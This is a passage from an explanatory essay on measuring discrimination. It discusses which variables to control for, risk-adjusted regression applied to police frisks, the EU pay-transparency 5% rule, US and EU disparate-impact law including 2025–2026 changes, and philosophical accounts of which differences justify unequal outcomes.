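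Suppose that 70% of white employees and 30% of black employees have diplomas, and the company promotes 35% of white employees and 15% of black employees. If we compare people with the same experience and education, there is no gap. If we compare people with the same experience only, the average gap is 20 percentage points. The second comparison is the relevant one if experience matters for the job and the diploma does not. The first comparison is still useful because it shows that the company applied its rule equally to both races.

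Redlining originally meant lenders refusing mortgages in minority neighbourhoods. As with the car insurers' postcodes, comparing people within neighbourhoods would not reveal the discrimination. *Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter, argues that relying on an irrelevant criterion can be functionally equivalent to relying on group membership if it systematically disadvantages a group. This can happen even when the decision-maker does not intend it.

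In practice, variables are seldom completely irrelevant. Even at Duke Power, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge, employees with diplomas may have done slightly better work than equally experienced colleagues without them. If so, an analyst would be wrong either to control for education or to leave it out. Controlling for it would excuse a rule that gave the diploma far too much weight, while leaving it out would treat the small difference in performance as discrimination.

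### Controlling for everything

Several variables can together hide a disparity that none of them would hide alone. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who play golf and have a landline, though neither affects repayment. In group A, 80% of applicants play golf and 80% have a landline. In group B, both figures are 40%. The two characteristics are unrelated within each group, so the lender approves 64% of group A and 16% of group B.

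The gap is 48 points overall and 40 points among golfers, since 80% of group A's golfers and 40% of group B's have a landline. There is no gap among people with the same values of both variables, so parity within strata is vacuous in Ritov and colleagues' sense.

The problem is especially likely with algorithms, because an analyst can often obtain every input. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) point out that lenders' algorithms exclude race and gender to comply with the law but can still inadvertently favour some groups. A test that compares only applicants with identical inputs cannot detect this.

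### Leaving out a variable that matters

An analyst who reacts to these examples by controlling for very little will make the opposite mistake. If loan officers consider payment history that differs between racial groups but is missing from the data, a fair bank may seem to discriminate. Jung and colleagues think omitted-variable bias is the norm, because researchers can rarely measure everything relevant to a decision.

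Omitting a variable can also hide discrimination, as Oaxaca noted. Suppose a company hires 45% of the men and 35% of the women who apply for an easy position, and 20% of the men and 10% of the women who apply for a hard one. If 700 of 1,000 women and 300 of 1,000 men apply for the easy position and the rest apply for the hard one, the company hires 275 people of each sex. The pooled hiring rates are equal, even though the rate for women is ten percentage points lower in each position.

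Fortune (2026) reports on a study in which researchers criticise New York City's guidance for auditors of hiring software. The guidance appears to tell auditors to pool data across positions and employers, which the researchers argue masks disparities. They recommend measuring the effect on each group position by position.

Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Inference for Social Discrimination Reasoning*, give an example in which adjusting for differences between individuals makes a gap larger. They look at the 15 people most similar to one rejected woman. Four of the seven women and three of the eight men were rejected, so the women's rejection rate is about 20 percentage points higher. But the five accepted men have characteristics more typical of women than the three rejected men do. They measure this with a *propensity score*, the probability that someone belongs to the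 protected group (here, women) given their other characteristics. Each man with a score *e* gets the weight e/(1 − e), so the accepted men count for more, which lowers the men's weighted rejection rate and widens the gap.

The accepted men have scores of 0.8 and the rejected men 0.5, so each accepted man counts four times as much as each rejected one. This weighting lowers the men's rejection rate from 3/8 to 3/23 and widens the gap from 20 points to 44. The original comparison understated the woman's disadvantage because it gave too much weight to men who were unlike the women.

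Qureshi and colleagues choose variables for the propensity score by taking those associated with both group membership and the decision, then removing any that almost duplicate group membership. This would remove a variable such as "wife or husband". But it would keep job grade in the example of the firm, since job grade is associated with both sex and pay and is far from a duplicate of sex. The rule can't detect a tainted variable, because association doesn't show how people came to have their values of it.

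### Comparing people of equal risk

Jung and colleagues designed *risk-adjusted regression* to deal with both kinds of error. The analyst uses all the variables instead of choosing which to include, but only to estimate how well a decision about each person would serve the decision-maker's legitimate aim. In their main example, New York police officers decide whether to frisk people they have stopped, and the legitimate aim is to find weapons and protect the officer. The method has three steps.

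1. Estimate each person's risk μ, the probability that a frisk would find a weapon, from everything recorded before the frisk, including race.
2. Compare how often officers frisk people of different races who have the same estimated risk.
3. Calculate how much the result could change if officers saw something that the records omit.

In the second step, they fit the equation

log odds of a frisk = θ(race) + g(μ),

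where odds are the probability of a frisk divided by the probability of no frisk. The function g allows the frisk rate to vary with risk, and θ, which is zero for white people, measures the remaining difference between races. A feature such as a bulge in someone's clothing can influence the comparison only as far as it helps to predict weapons. Features that officers rely on but that predict nothing can no longer excuse a disparity.

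The first step includes race because a model without it can misjudge risk. Similarly, a model of reoffending that ignores sex would overestimate the risk for women, who reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records.

Jung and colleagues studied 2.2 million stops from 2008 to 2011. They trained the risk model on people frisked in the first two years and applied it to everyone stopped in the next two. The table gives the odds of a frisk for black and Hispanic people, relative to white people.

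| What the analyst controls for | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Nearly every recorded feature | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. Controlling for nearly everything in the records removes most of this difference. One reason is that the records include features such as "furtive movements", which are associated with race but predict weapons poorly. Controlling only for the risk that a person is carrying a weapon makes the disparity larger than in the raw figures, because the white people police stopped were more likely to be carrying one.

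The figure of 1.2 suggests that officers treated people differently by race even when everything they wrote down was the same. The figure of 2.0 suggests that their criteria, whatever the motive, burdened black people more than the risk of weapons could justify. Officers responded so little to risk that they frisked more than 40% of even the lowest-risk people.

To test the method, Jung and colleagues simulated ten million stops in which officers' decisions depended only on features from the real records other than race. At equal risk, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for black people as for white people, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people. A regression that controlled for every feature found almost no difference between the races, while the risk-adjusted regression came very close to the true figures. The simulation is good evidence that controlling for everything can hide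 a large disparity even when nobody has intentionally discriminated.

### How much could a hidden factor change the result?

Officers may notice things that their forms don't record, such as a nervous answer. The people they frisk would then be riskier than people with the same recorded features whom they don't frisk, so the model would overestimate the risk of those they don't frisk.

Jung and colleagues imagined a hidden yes-or-no factor that raised both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. They let it multiply each of these odds by up to three and apply to any share of each racial group. Even in the worst case, black and Hispanic people were still more likely to be frisked than white people with the same risk of having a weapon, including when the analysis controlled for location.

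The limit of three needs a justification, since a strong enough hidden factor could explain any disparity. Jung and colleagues tested it by deleting 20 features from their simulated data, including whether the person fitted a suspect's description, and their range still comfortably contained the true disparity. Deleting so much made little difference because a hidden factor changes the result much only if it is fairly common and also related to race, risk and the decision. "Suspicious object", for instance, predicts weapons but is rare. This is a reasonable way to set a limit, although it assumes that what officers fail to record is no more important than what they do record.

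In the later version of the paper, Jung and colleagues use a different test. They assume only that estimated and true risks differ on average by no more than a set amount, then search for the true risks that would change the disparity most while remaining consistent with how often officers found weapons on the people they frisked. An average error of 0.7 percentage points corresponds to a simulation with severe hidden confounding and is large compared with the overall weapon rate of about 1.7%.

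Jung and colleagues divided police precincts into three bands by the racial composition of stops and found broadly similar disparities in each. But in the band where at least 97% of stops were of non-white people, an error of 0.7 points could have reversed the disparity or hidden one about ten times as large. The result for that band is therefore much less secure than the citywide result, probably because the band included so few stops of white people.

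### When the measure of risk is biased

In risk-adjusted regression, analysts choose an outcome to predict instead of choosing which variables to control for. If discrimination has affected the records of that outcome, the method will treat the discrimination as a legitimate difference in risk.

Suppose a firm promotes people it expects to succeed in a senior post, and judges success by supervisors' reports. The supervisors recognise every successful man but only 60% of successful women. A woman with an 80% chance of success therefore has only a 48% chance of a good report.

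| | True chance of success | Chance of a good report | Promotion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with strong records | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Women with strong records | 80% | 48% | 30% |
| Men with weaker records | 48% | 48% | 30% |
| Women with weaker records | 48% | 29% | 10% |

A model trained on the biased reports gives women with strong records the same score as men with weaker records. The firm promotes 30% of each group, so the risk-adjusted disparity is zero. Yet a woman with a strong record is half as likely to be promoted as a man who would do the job equally well. The sensitivity analyses would not help unless the analyst allowed for errors in the outcome itself, because the model predicts the biased reports perfectly.

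If the analyst left sex out of the model here, women and men with equally strong records would get the same score and the disparity would reappear. That is a reason to try the model both with and without sex, although the version without it would be wrong if women and men with the same record really differed. When Jung and colleagues repeated their analysis of the New York data with race left out of the risk model, Black and Hispanic people still had substantially higher frisk rates than white people at every level of risk.

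A weapon found in a frisk is also better evidence than a supervisor's opinion, so New York frisks are a favourable case for the method. Arrests are a worse measure of crime, for the reasons discussed with the Broward County estimates. The blog post *Measuring Fraud and Fairness* reproduces an abstract of work by Sharad Goel, one of the method's developers. The abstract includes a warning that analysts must define and measure the target carefully or they will entrench the bias in the data.

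Risk may not be the only legitimate consideration either. Police might argue for more frisks in high-crime areas as a deterrent, so Jung and colleagues added location in the last row of the table. But they acknowledge that every such addition can bring back included-variable bias, because location may be associated with race for reasons unrelated to deterrence.

Opposite disparities at different levels of risk can also cancel out. In New York, officers frisked Hispanic people more often than black people among those at low risk, but less often among those at high risk. Which group seems worse off then depends on how the analyst averages over the levels of risk.

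### Checks an analyst can run

Before controlling for a variable, an analyst can ask when its value was set and who set it. A qualification that an employee earned before joining the firm cannot result from the firm's own discrimination, though it may reflect someone else's. But the firm's discrimination can affect a job grade or personal rating, and controlling for either may then hide it. Whether a control is appropriate also depends on which decision the analyst is studying. Job grade is a reasonable control in a study of how one manager sets bonuses if that manager has no influence over promotions, but not in a study of the whole firm.

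If the decision-maker influenced the variable, the variable should itself be tested for disparity as an outcome. In the pay example, the test is whether women reach the senior grade as often as men with the same earlier qualifications and experience. It would reveal the 30-point difference in promotion rates, which a comparison of pay within grades misses. A disparity in the explanatory variable doesn't prove that the variable is tainted, as the Harvard ratings show, but someone has to explain the disparity before using the variable to explain anything else.

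The analyst should also check whether the variable predicts what the decision-maker legitimately wants, and how strongly. Ayres suggests capping the influence of a doubtful variable at a justifiable level. Jung and colleagues say such caps are hard to set and defend in practice, and regard their own method as a formal version of the same idea.

Reporting the gap with and without the disputed variable shows how much the result depends on it. If the two figures are close, the dispute hardly matters. If they are far apart, the truth may lie between them, as it did when a fair firm would have promoted 45 women, but it doesn't have to. If the women at the firm were better qualified than the men, a fair firm would pay them more on average, and both the £0 and the £6,000 would understate the discrimination.

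Data from before the sample was selected are valuable for the same reason. Records of an employer's rejected applicants, or of people whom police saw but did not stop, can reveal discrimination that no analysis of employees or stops would detect. Without such records, the analyst can at least limit the conclusion to the later decision and report how many people had no counterparts in the other group, such as the 300 calm black pedestrians whom police stopped.

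## Which explanations do courts and regulators accept?

A court has to rule for one side even when the evidence about a disputed variable is inconclusive. Discrimination law therefore has to settle which explanations are acceptable, who must justify them, and how strong the justification must be.

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination claim. In a *disparate treatment* claim, a worker alleges that the employer intentionally treated someone worse because of a protected attribute. In a *disparate impact* claim, the worker alleges that a rule that applies to everyone excludes one group more than another without a good enough reason. Explanatory variables matter most in disparate impact claims, because the employer usually offers the rule itself as the explanation.

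### Business necessity

The Supreme Court first accepted a disparate-impact claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the case about the diploma requirement. In North Carolina in 1960, 34% of white men and 12% of black men had finished high school. Duke Power had also introduced two general ability tests on 2 July 1965, the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, took effect. The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held unanimously that good intentions were no defence and that a requirement that excluded black workers had to be related to job performance.

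A company vice-president had testified that the requirements would improve the general quality of the workforce. The Court wanted evidence about the jobs themselves, and that evidence weighed against the requirements because employees without diplomas had continued to do the work well.

In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court made the defence much easier for employers, who had only to produce some evidence of a business justification. The workers then had to persuade the court that the justification was wrong. Congress reversed this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which sets out the test in three steps.

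1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer with less disparate impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

A variable can be relevant to a job without justifying the weight an employer gives it. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* comes from a case about a Philadelphia transit authority that required applicants for its police force to run a mile and a half in 12 minutes. Almost 60% of male applicants passed, compared with 12% of female applicants. Nobody doubted that police officers need to be fit, but in 1999 a federal appeals court held that the cut-off had to reflect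 the minimum fitness needed to do the job successfully. The authority then produced more evidence about how well people who failed the test could perform police tasks, and in 2002 the same court accepted the cut-off. The definition of a resolving variable doesn't include a similar limit on the weight a variable can be given.

### Whom to compare

The first step requires a comparison group. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the federal government accused a suburban school district near St Louis of refusing to hire black teachers. The district pointed out that few of its pupils were black either. The Supreme Court rejected that comparison and held that the district's teachers should be compared with qualified teachers in the relevant labour market.

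The parties still disagreed about whether that market included the city of St Louis. The district argued that the city's teachers should not count, because the city had been trying to maintain a teaching staff that was half black. Over two school years the district hired 405 teachers, of whom 15 were black.

| Labour market | Black share of teachers | Expected black hires | Actual black hires | Standard deviations below expected |
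|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and surrounding county | 15.4% | 62 | 15 | 6.5 |
| County only | 5.7% | 23 | 15 | 1.7 |

Courts tend to become suspicious when a difference reaches two or three standard deviations. Chance alone produces a difference of at least two standard deviations, in either direction, about 5% of the time. By this standard, the first comparison is overwhelming evidence and the second is weak. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which comparison was appropriate. The choice depended on facts such as how much the city's policy had drawn black teachers away from the suburbs.

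*Hazelwood* concerned intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court applied the same principle to disparate impact in *Wards Cove*. The Alaskan salmon canneries in that case employed mostly non-white workers on the canning lines and mostly white workers in other, generally better-paid jobs. An appeals court had relied on this contrast alone. The Supreme Court said that most cannery workers might not be qualified for the other jobs, or might not want them, and that the racial makeup of those jobs should be compared with that of the qualified people available for them. The 1991 Act did not overturn this part of the decision.

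Comparing only qualified people treats qualification as an explanatory variable. This works only if the qualification itself is undisputed, unlike the diploma in *Griggs*.

Data on actual applicants can also be misleading if a rule has discouraged people from applying. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), Alabama required prison guards to be at least five feet two inches tall and to weigh at least 120 pounds. Together these rules excluded about 41% of American women and less than 1% of men. The Court accepted these national figures because women who knew they were too small would probably not have applied.

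### Which controls a pay comparison needs

In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the Supreme Court considered how complete a regression has to be. Until 1965, North Carolina's agricultural advice service had separate branches for black and white staff and paid the black staff less. It then merged the branches but did not fully close the pay gap. The workers' expert compared employees with the same job title, education and length of service, and found that black employees earned $331 a year less than white ones in 1974 and $395 less in 1975.

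The appeals court had refused to consider these results because the regression left out some variables that might affect pay, such as differences between counties. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that a regression that accounts for the major factors can be good evidence. A missing variable normally affects the weight of the evidence, not whether a court may consider it. Workers have to show that discrimination is more likely than not, which doesn't require them to measure every factor that affects pay. The employer had said only that many factors influence salaries, without trying to show that accounting for them removed the gap.

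This is a sensible way to handle omitted-variable bias, because the employer usually has the best data on how it sets pay. An employer that believes a missing variable matters can add it and report the result. But *Bazemore* does little to prevent the opposite mistake of controlling for too much.

Later courts have had to deal with that mistake, particularly when universities use academic rank to explain differences in pay. In *Ottaviani v. State University of New York at New Paltz* (1989), a federal appeals court asked whether discrimination had affected the ranks themselves. The court found too little evidence of this, so it allowed the university to control for rank. It asked the right question, the same one that divided the experts on Harvard's personal rating. The answer depends heavily on who has to prove that discrimination affected the ranks or ratings.

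A separate law, the Equal Pay Act of 1963, lists the acceptable explanations for paying women and men differently for equal work. An employer can rely on seniority, merit, the quantity or quality of output, or any "factor other than sex". Courts disagree about how broad that last category is. In *Rizo v. Yovino* (2020), a school official in Fresno County, California, challenged a system that paid new staff 5% more than their previous salary. The appeals court for the western states held that previous pay was not a valid reason, because a factor must be related to the job and an earlier salary may reflect an earlier employer's discrimination. The appeals court in Chicago had accepted previous pay in 2005. Under its approach, employers can each treat women and men alike and still collectively preserve a pay gap that someone else created.

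### A fair total does not excuse an unfair test

*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) concerned promotions to supervisor in a state welfare department. Candidates first had to pass a written test, and the state then chose from those who passed.

| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed the test | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) |
| Won promotion | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) |

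The pass rate for black candidates was 68% of the rate for white candidates, well below the four-fifths guideline. Yet the state eventually promoted a larger share of the black candidates than of the white candidates, and it argued that this "bottom line" was a defense to the complaint.

The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. It held that Title VII protects individuals, so the state could not excuse the exclusion of some black candidates by treating others well. The state had to show that the test was related to the job. Justice Powell replied for the dissenters that disparate impact is inherently about groups, and that it makes little sense to measure harm to a group at one stage while ignoring the group's final result. His objection has some force, but if the test was irrelevant to the job, promoting 11 black candidates did not help the 22 whom it had excluded.

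The majority refused to let a disparity at one stage of a selection process cancel an opposite disparity at another. Disparities can cancel in a similar way when an auditor averages across strata, although stages differ from strata because the same people move from one stage to the next. The majority's rule may protect workers less when an algorithm makes the decisions. The 1991 Act lets workers challenge a whole process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated. A court could well treat a model that combines hundreds of inputs into one score this way, and a harmful input would then matter only if it affected the final scores.

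### American law since 2025

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Taft's *Executive Order 14281*). The order directs all agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to review existing cases and settlements, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). The administration argues that liability for unequal outcomes pushes employers to balance their workforces by race. *Trump's Executive Order*, by the Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, calls this a fundamental misunderstanding of the law.

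An agency can repeal its own regulations and stop bringing cases, but only Congress can repeal a statute. The order's effects therefore vary widely between fields.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its offices in September 2025 to close their disparate-impact cases. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, it has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. But the three steps of the 1991 Act are still law, and workers can still sue once the EEOC has closed their cases.

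The Justice Department now reads those steps differently. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion on 9 June 2026 concluding that disparate-impact law forbids only practices that suggest a "significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". The office would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are related to the job, and would require an employer to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful. Workers would have to show that the practice itself caused the disparity, and that any alternative would serve the employer equally well.

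The executive branch treats such opinions as binding, but courts do not have to follow them. This opinion is hard to reconcile with the 1991 Act, which requires the employer to persuade the court that a practice is necessary. Under the office's standard, Duke Power's hope of a better workforce might well have been enough to justify its requirements. The office argues that the Constitution requires the narrower reading, but the Supreme Court has not yet decided whether it does.

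Much less of disparate-impact law remains in education, health and transport. Title VI of the 1964 Act bans racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, but its rules on disparate impact came from agency regulations. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue to enforce those regulations, which left enforcement to the agencies. The Justice Department repealed its regulations in December 2025. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar final rule from the health department.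 Someone who believes that a university's neutral rule unfairly excludes black applicants can now use Title VI only by alleging intentional discrimination.

Credit and housing lie between these cases. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not expressly mention disparate impact, and lenders looked mainly to regulations for the standard. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has rolled back its fair-lending rule. It has also withdrawn advice on credit programmes for underserved communities (Law360, *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

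The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, although a statistical disparity alone is not enough to support one. In January 2026, the housing department proposed removing its regulation on these claims and leaving the matter to the courts. Removing the regulation would not affect the 2015 ruling.

States have moved in different directions. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using artificial intelligence in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using ZIP codes as a substitute for protected attributes. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025. Texas repeats the federal test in its employment law, as vLex's *Burden of Proof in Disparate Impact Cases* shows, but under its 2026 law on artificial intelligence, a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent to discriminate. According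 to the National Association of Realtors, the executive order also directs the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact. Some of these state laws may therefore face a challenge.

### Objective justification in Europe

In European law, the equivalent of disparate impact is *indirect discrimination*. It occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are appropriate and necessary. This defence is called objective justification.

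The European Court of Justice set out a test for such explanations in *Bilka* (1986). A German department store excluded most part-time workers, who were mainly women, from its pension scheme. The store said it wanted to encourage full-time work because part-timers avoided late afternoons and Saturdays. It had to show that it really needed more full-time staff, that excluding part-timers from the pension would help to get them, and that the exclusion was necessary. To judge necessity, a national court might ask whether the store could have paid extra for Saturdays instead.

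The Court considered several explanatory variables in *Danfoss* (1989). A Danish company paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage, then added supplements for flexibility, training and seniority. In a sample of 157 workers, men earned 6.85% more than women on average. Nobody outside the company could tell how it calculated them, so the Court required the company to prove that the supplements were not discriminatory.

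The Court then considered each variable separately. An employer could reward seniority without special justification, because experience usually improves performance. It could reward training that was important for the worker's particular tasks. If "flexibility" meant willingness to work varied hours, the employer had to show that this, too, was important for those tasks. But if it meant the quality of someone's work, and women consistently scored lower, the Court would conclude that the employer had misapplied the criterion, because it was inconceivable that women's work was generally worse.

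That last step treats a disparity in the explanatory variable as proof that the variable is tainted. This presumption is reasonable for women's work in general but less safe for a single company, where the women might happen to be newer or less well trained. The Court also qualified its generous treatment of seniority in *Cadman* (2006), where it held that an employer must justify using length of service if a worker raises serious doubts about whether longer service improves performance in that job.

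European judges can also divide a gap into justified and unjustified parts. *Enderby* (1993) concerned English speech therapists, most of whom were women, who earned less than pharmacists. The Court held that the employer could not justify the difference merely by showing that the two professions had negotiated their pay separately. A shortage of pharmacists could justify only as much of the difference as it accounted for. If pharmacists earned £2,000 more and the shortage explained £500 of this, the employer would still have to justify the other £1,500. This resembles the division of a gap into explained and unexplained parts, except that the explanation must also be legitimate.

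### A worst-stratum rule for pay

In 2024 women in the EU earned 11.1% less per hour than men on average, according to *International Equal Pay Day* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023, as published by the Council of the EU, requires employers with at least 100 workers to report both the overall difference between women's and men's pay and the difference within each category of workers who do the same work or work of equal value.

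An employer must carry out a *joint pay assessment* with workers' representatives if three conditions are all met:

- average pay differs between women and men by at least 5% in any category;
- the employer has not justified the difference by objective, gender-neutral criteria;
- the employer has not remedied it within six months of reporting.

The word "any" makes the first condition a worst-stratum rule. If gap(c) is the percentage difference in category c, in either direction, the condition is

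max gap(c) ≥ 5%.

An employer with 1,000 workers meets it if there is a 6% gap in one category of 20 people and none anywhere else.

The rule also shares a weakness with other worst-case scores, which is that small groups can trigger it by chance. Suppose a category contains five women and five men, and individual pay varies with a standard deviation of 10% for reasons unrelated to sex. Chance alone would produce a gap of at least 5% about 43% of the time, and an employer with ten such categories would almost certainly have at least one gap that large. With 100 women and 100 men in a category, the probability falls to about 0.04%. The Directive has no exception for small categories, but the other two conditions reduce the harm, since the employer can explain the difference or correct it. A 5% gap is better treated as a reason to demand an explanation than as a finding of discrimination.

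Much therefore depends on who defines the categories. In the European Commission's original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)93*, the employer alone specified them. The final text requires the employer to group workers "in a non-arbitrary manner", in cooperation with workers' representatives where national law or practice provides for this. The criteria must include skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions, and must not undervalue relevant soft skills.

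In the earlier example, a firm with biased promotions pays its men £52,000 on average and its women £46,000, although it pays everyone in the same grade equally. If each grade is a category, the rule requires no joint assessment. If senior and junior staff do work of equal value, they belong in one category, which has a gap of 11.5%. If the senior work is more valuable, the separate categories are correct and the rule misses the discrimination in promotions. The firm would still have to report the overall gap, which might lead someone to ask about it.

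The rule can still cover discrimination that a comparison within job titles would miss. Cleaners, who may be mostly women, belong in the same category as refuse collectors if their work is of equal value, even though their titles differ. The Directive also bars employers from asking applicants about their previous pay, the variable on which American courts disagree.

EU countries had until 7 June 2026 to put the Directive into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2023/970*, 2023). Only Slovakia, Italy, Lithuania and Malta met the deadline (Simpson and Dian-Hansell, *The Transposition Deadline Has Passed And Most Member States Missed It*). Greece had followed by mid-September (Euractiv, *Règles de transparence salariale*, 2026). Belgium, Estonia and Poland had adopted part of the law, 13 countries were working on bills, and six, including Germany, had published no bill. The Commission had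 not yet begun formal proceedings against any of them. In November it criticised the delays in Germany and elsewhere (dpa, *EU: Ab jetzt arbeiten Frauen symbolisch kostenlos*, 2026).

Until a country puts the Directive into national law, its private employers generally have no duty to follow the reporting rules, although workers can still rely on the right to equal pay in the EU treaties. Even with a national law in place, the first reports are not due until June 2027, and employers with 100 to 149 workers have until 2031. So there is no evidence yet about how the 5% rule works in practice.

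### Who has to prove that an explanation is legitimate?

The two systems require similar kinds of reason but divide the work of proving them differently.

| | US: disparate impact at work | US: intentional discrimination | EU: equal pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial disparity or other suspicious facts | Worker | Worker | Worker, unless the employer broke its transparency duties |
| Legitimacy of the explanation | Employer must prove it | Employer must offer a reason; worker must prove discrimination | Employer must prove it |
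| A less harmful alternative | Worker must show one | Not required | Employer must show that its means are necessary |

The European rules are more favourable to workers than the American ones. If an employer in Europe fails to report its pay gaps or refuses information that a worker is entitled to, it has to prove that it did not discriminate, even if the worker has no other evidence. Minor and clearly unintentional failures are exempt. This gives employers a reason to keep good records. In an American disparate-impact case, a worker who cannot get data on the employer's practices may not pass the first step.

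Neither system uses a test as mechanical as conditional statistical parity. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) examines this mismatch in British law, which resembles EU law on these points. Statistics can help a worker establish an initial case, but British courts have avoided fixed thresholds like the American four-fifths guideline. The same disparity may matter in one context but not another. Conditional demographic disparity, which Wachter and colleagues propose for European courts, has no fixed threshold either.

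Sargeant and Magnusson also argue that enforcing parity within strata can itself be unlawful if the groups really differ. British insurers, for example, may charge different prices by age when age affects risk. They propose a different target, *conditional estimation parity*. Let ε be a model's estimated probability for a person minus the true one. The condition is

E[ε | x_l, x_p] = E[ε | x_l],

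where x_l stands for the legitimate features and x_p for the protected group. In words, the model's average error should be the same for every group among people with the same legitimate features.

Suppose that, among drivers with the same record, younger ones have a 20% chance of making a claim and older ones a 10% chance. A model that predicts these figures violates conditional statistical parity but satisfies the new condition. A model that predicts 15% for everyone does the reverse, and leads to older drivers being overcharged. If the groups' true chances were equal, the two conditions would be the same.

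The proposal accounts for a decision-maker's responsibility for its own errors, which parity does not. But nobody observes the true probabilities, and meeting the condition does not guarantee that a decision is legal. A lender that accurately used race to predict defaults would meet it and still be discriminating directly.

Courts have rejected unequal treatment of men and women even when it was based on accurate predictions about each group. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer required women to pay about 15% more than men into a pension scheme because women live longer on average. The US Supreme Court held this unlawful because many women do not outlive the average man. The European Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion about insurance in *Test-Achats* (2011), so EU insurers can no longer base premiums on sex, even if sex predicts claims.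 They may still use other variables associated with sex if those variables affect risk in their own right.

Correcting a disparity can also break the law. New Haven threw out the results of its promotion exams for firefighters because it feared a disparate-impact claim. In the exam for lieutenant, 58% of white candidates and 32% of black candidates had passed. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment. To discard them lawfully, the city would have needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused a better alternative.

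The 1991 Act also forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex, which rules out the group-specific thresholds that some fairness methods produce. An American employer that wants to reduce a gap therefore runs less legal risk by redesigning a test before anyone takes it than by changing the results afterwards.

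## Which differences may fairly justify unequal outcomes?

Discrimination law accepts some explanations for a gap, such as a shortage of pharmacists, and rejects others, such as a diploma with no bearing on the job. Behind these rulings lies a moral question about which differences between people make unequal outcomes fair. *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (2022) puts the question in a general form. It calls whatever morally justifies unequal benefits a *justifier*, J, and suggests need, merit, responsibility and desert as candidates. Let U be the benefit that a person gets from a decision. Fairness between groups a and a′ then requires

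E[U | J = j, A = a] = E[U | J = j, A = a′]

for every value j. In words, people with equally good claims should benefit equally on average, whatever their group. If the benefit is simply admission and the justifier is choice of programme, this is conditional statistical parity. A dispute about the right strata is therefore often a dispute about J.

### Choices and circumstances

One answer, held by *luck egalitarians*, is that inequalities are fair when people are responsible for them and unjust when they come from circumstances people can't control. The best argument for this view is that ignoring choices is unfair to other people. If a woman could have applied to computer science but preferred medicine, giving her an easier route into medicine would take a place from someone who made the same choice and did better on the test. Many people seem to share this intuition. Loftus and colleagues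 cite studies in which most participants favoured some redistribution, but in ways that depended on how much control people had over their outcomes.

However, a gap is a fact about groups, and nobody chooses how a group behaves. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, consider two groups born with the same potential whose members later make different choices. One person's choice may reflect taste, but if thousands of women and men choose differently, something must have caused the pattern, and no individual applicant is responsible for it.

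This is a good objection to treating choice as a complete excuse, but an unchosen cause is not always unjust. Hertweck and colleagues give the example of parents who raise their children's IQ by reading them bedtime stories. Some philosophers think the resulting inequality is never unjust, even if the habit is more common in some cultures. A strict luck egalitarian would disagree, since children don't choose their parents. John Rawls's theory of justice permits inequalities that reflect people's native talents and motivation, provided that social class at birth has no influence on them and that the system does as much as possible for the least advantaged.

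Even a free choice does not justify every consequence an institution attaches to it. The women at the imaginary university chose medicine but had no control over how few places it had.

### Merit in an unequal society

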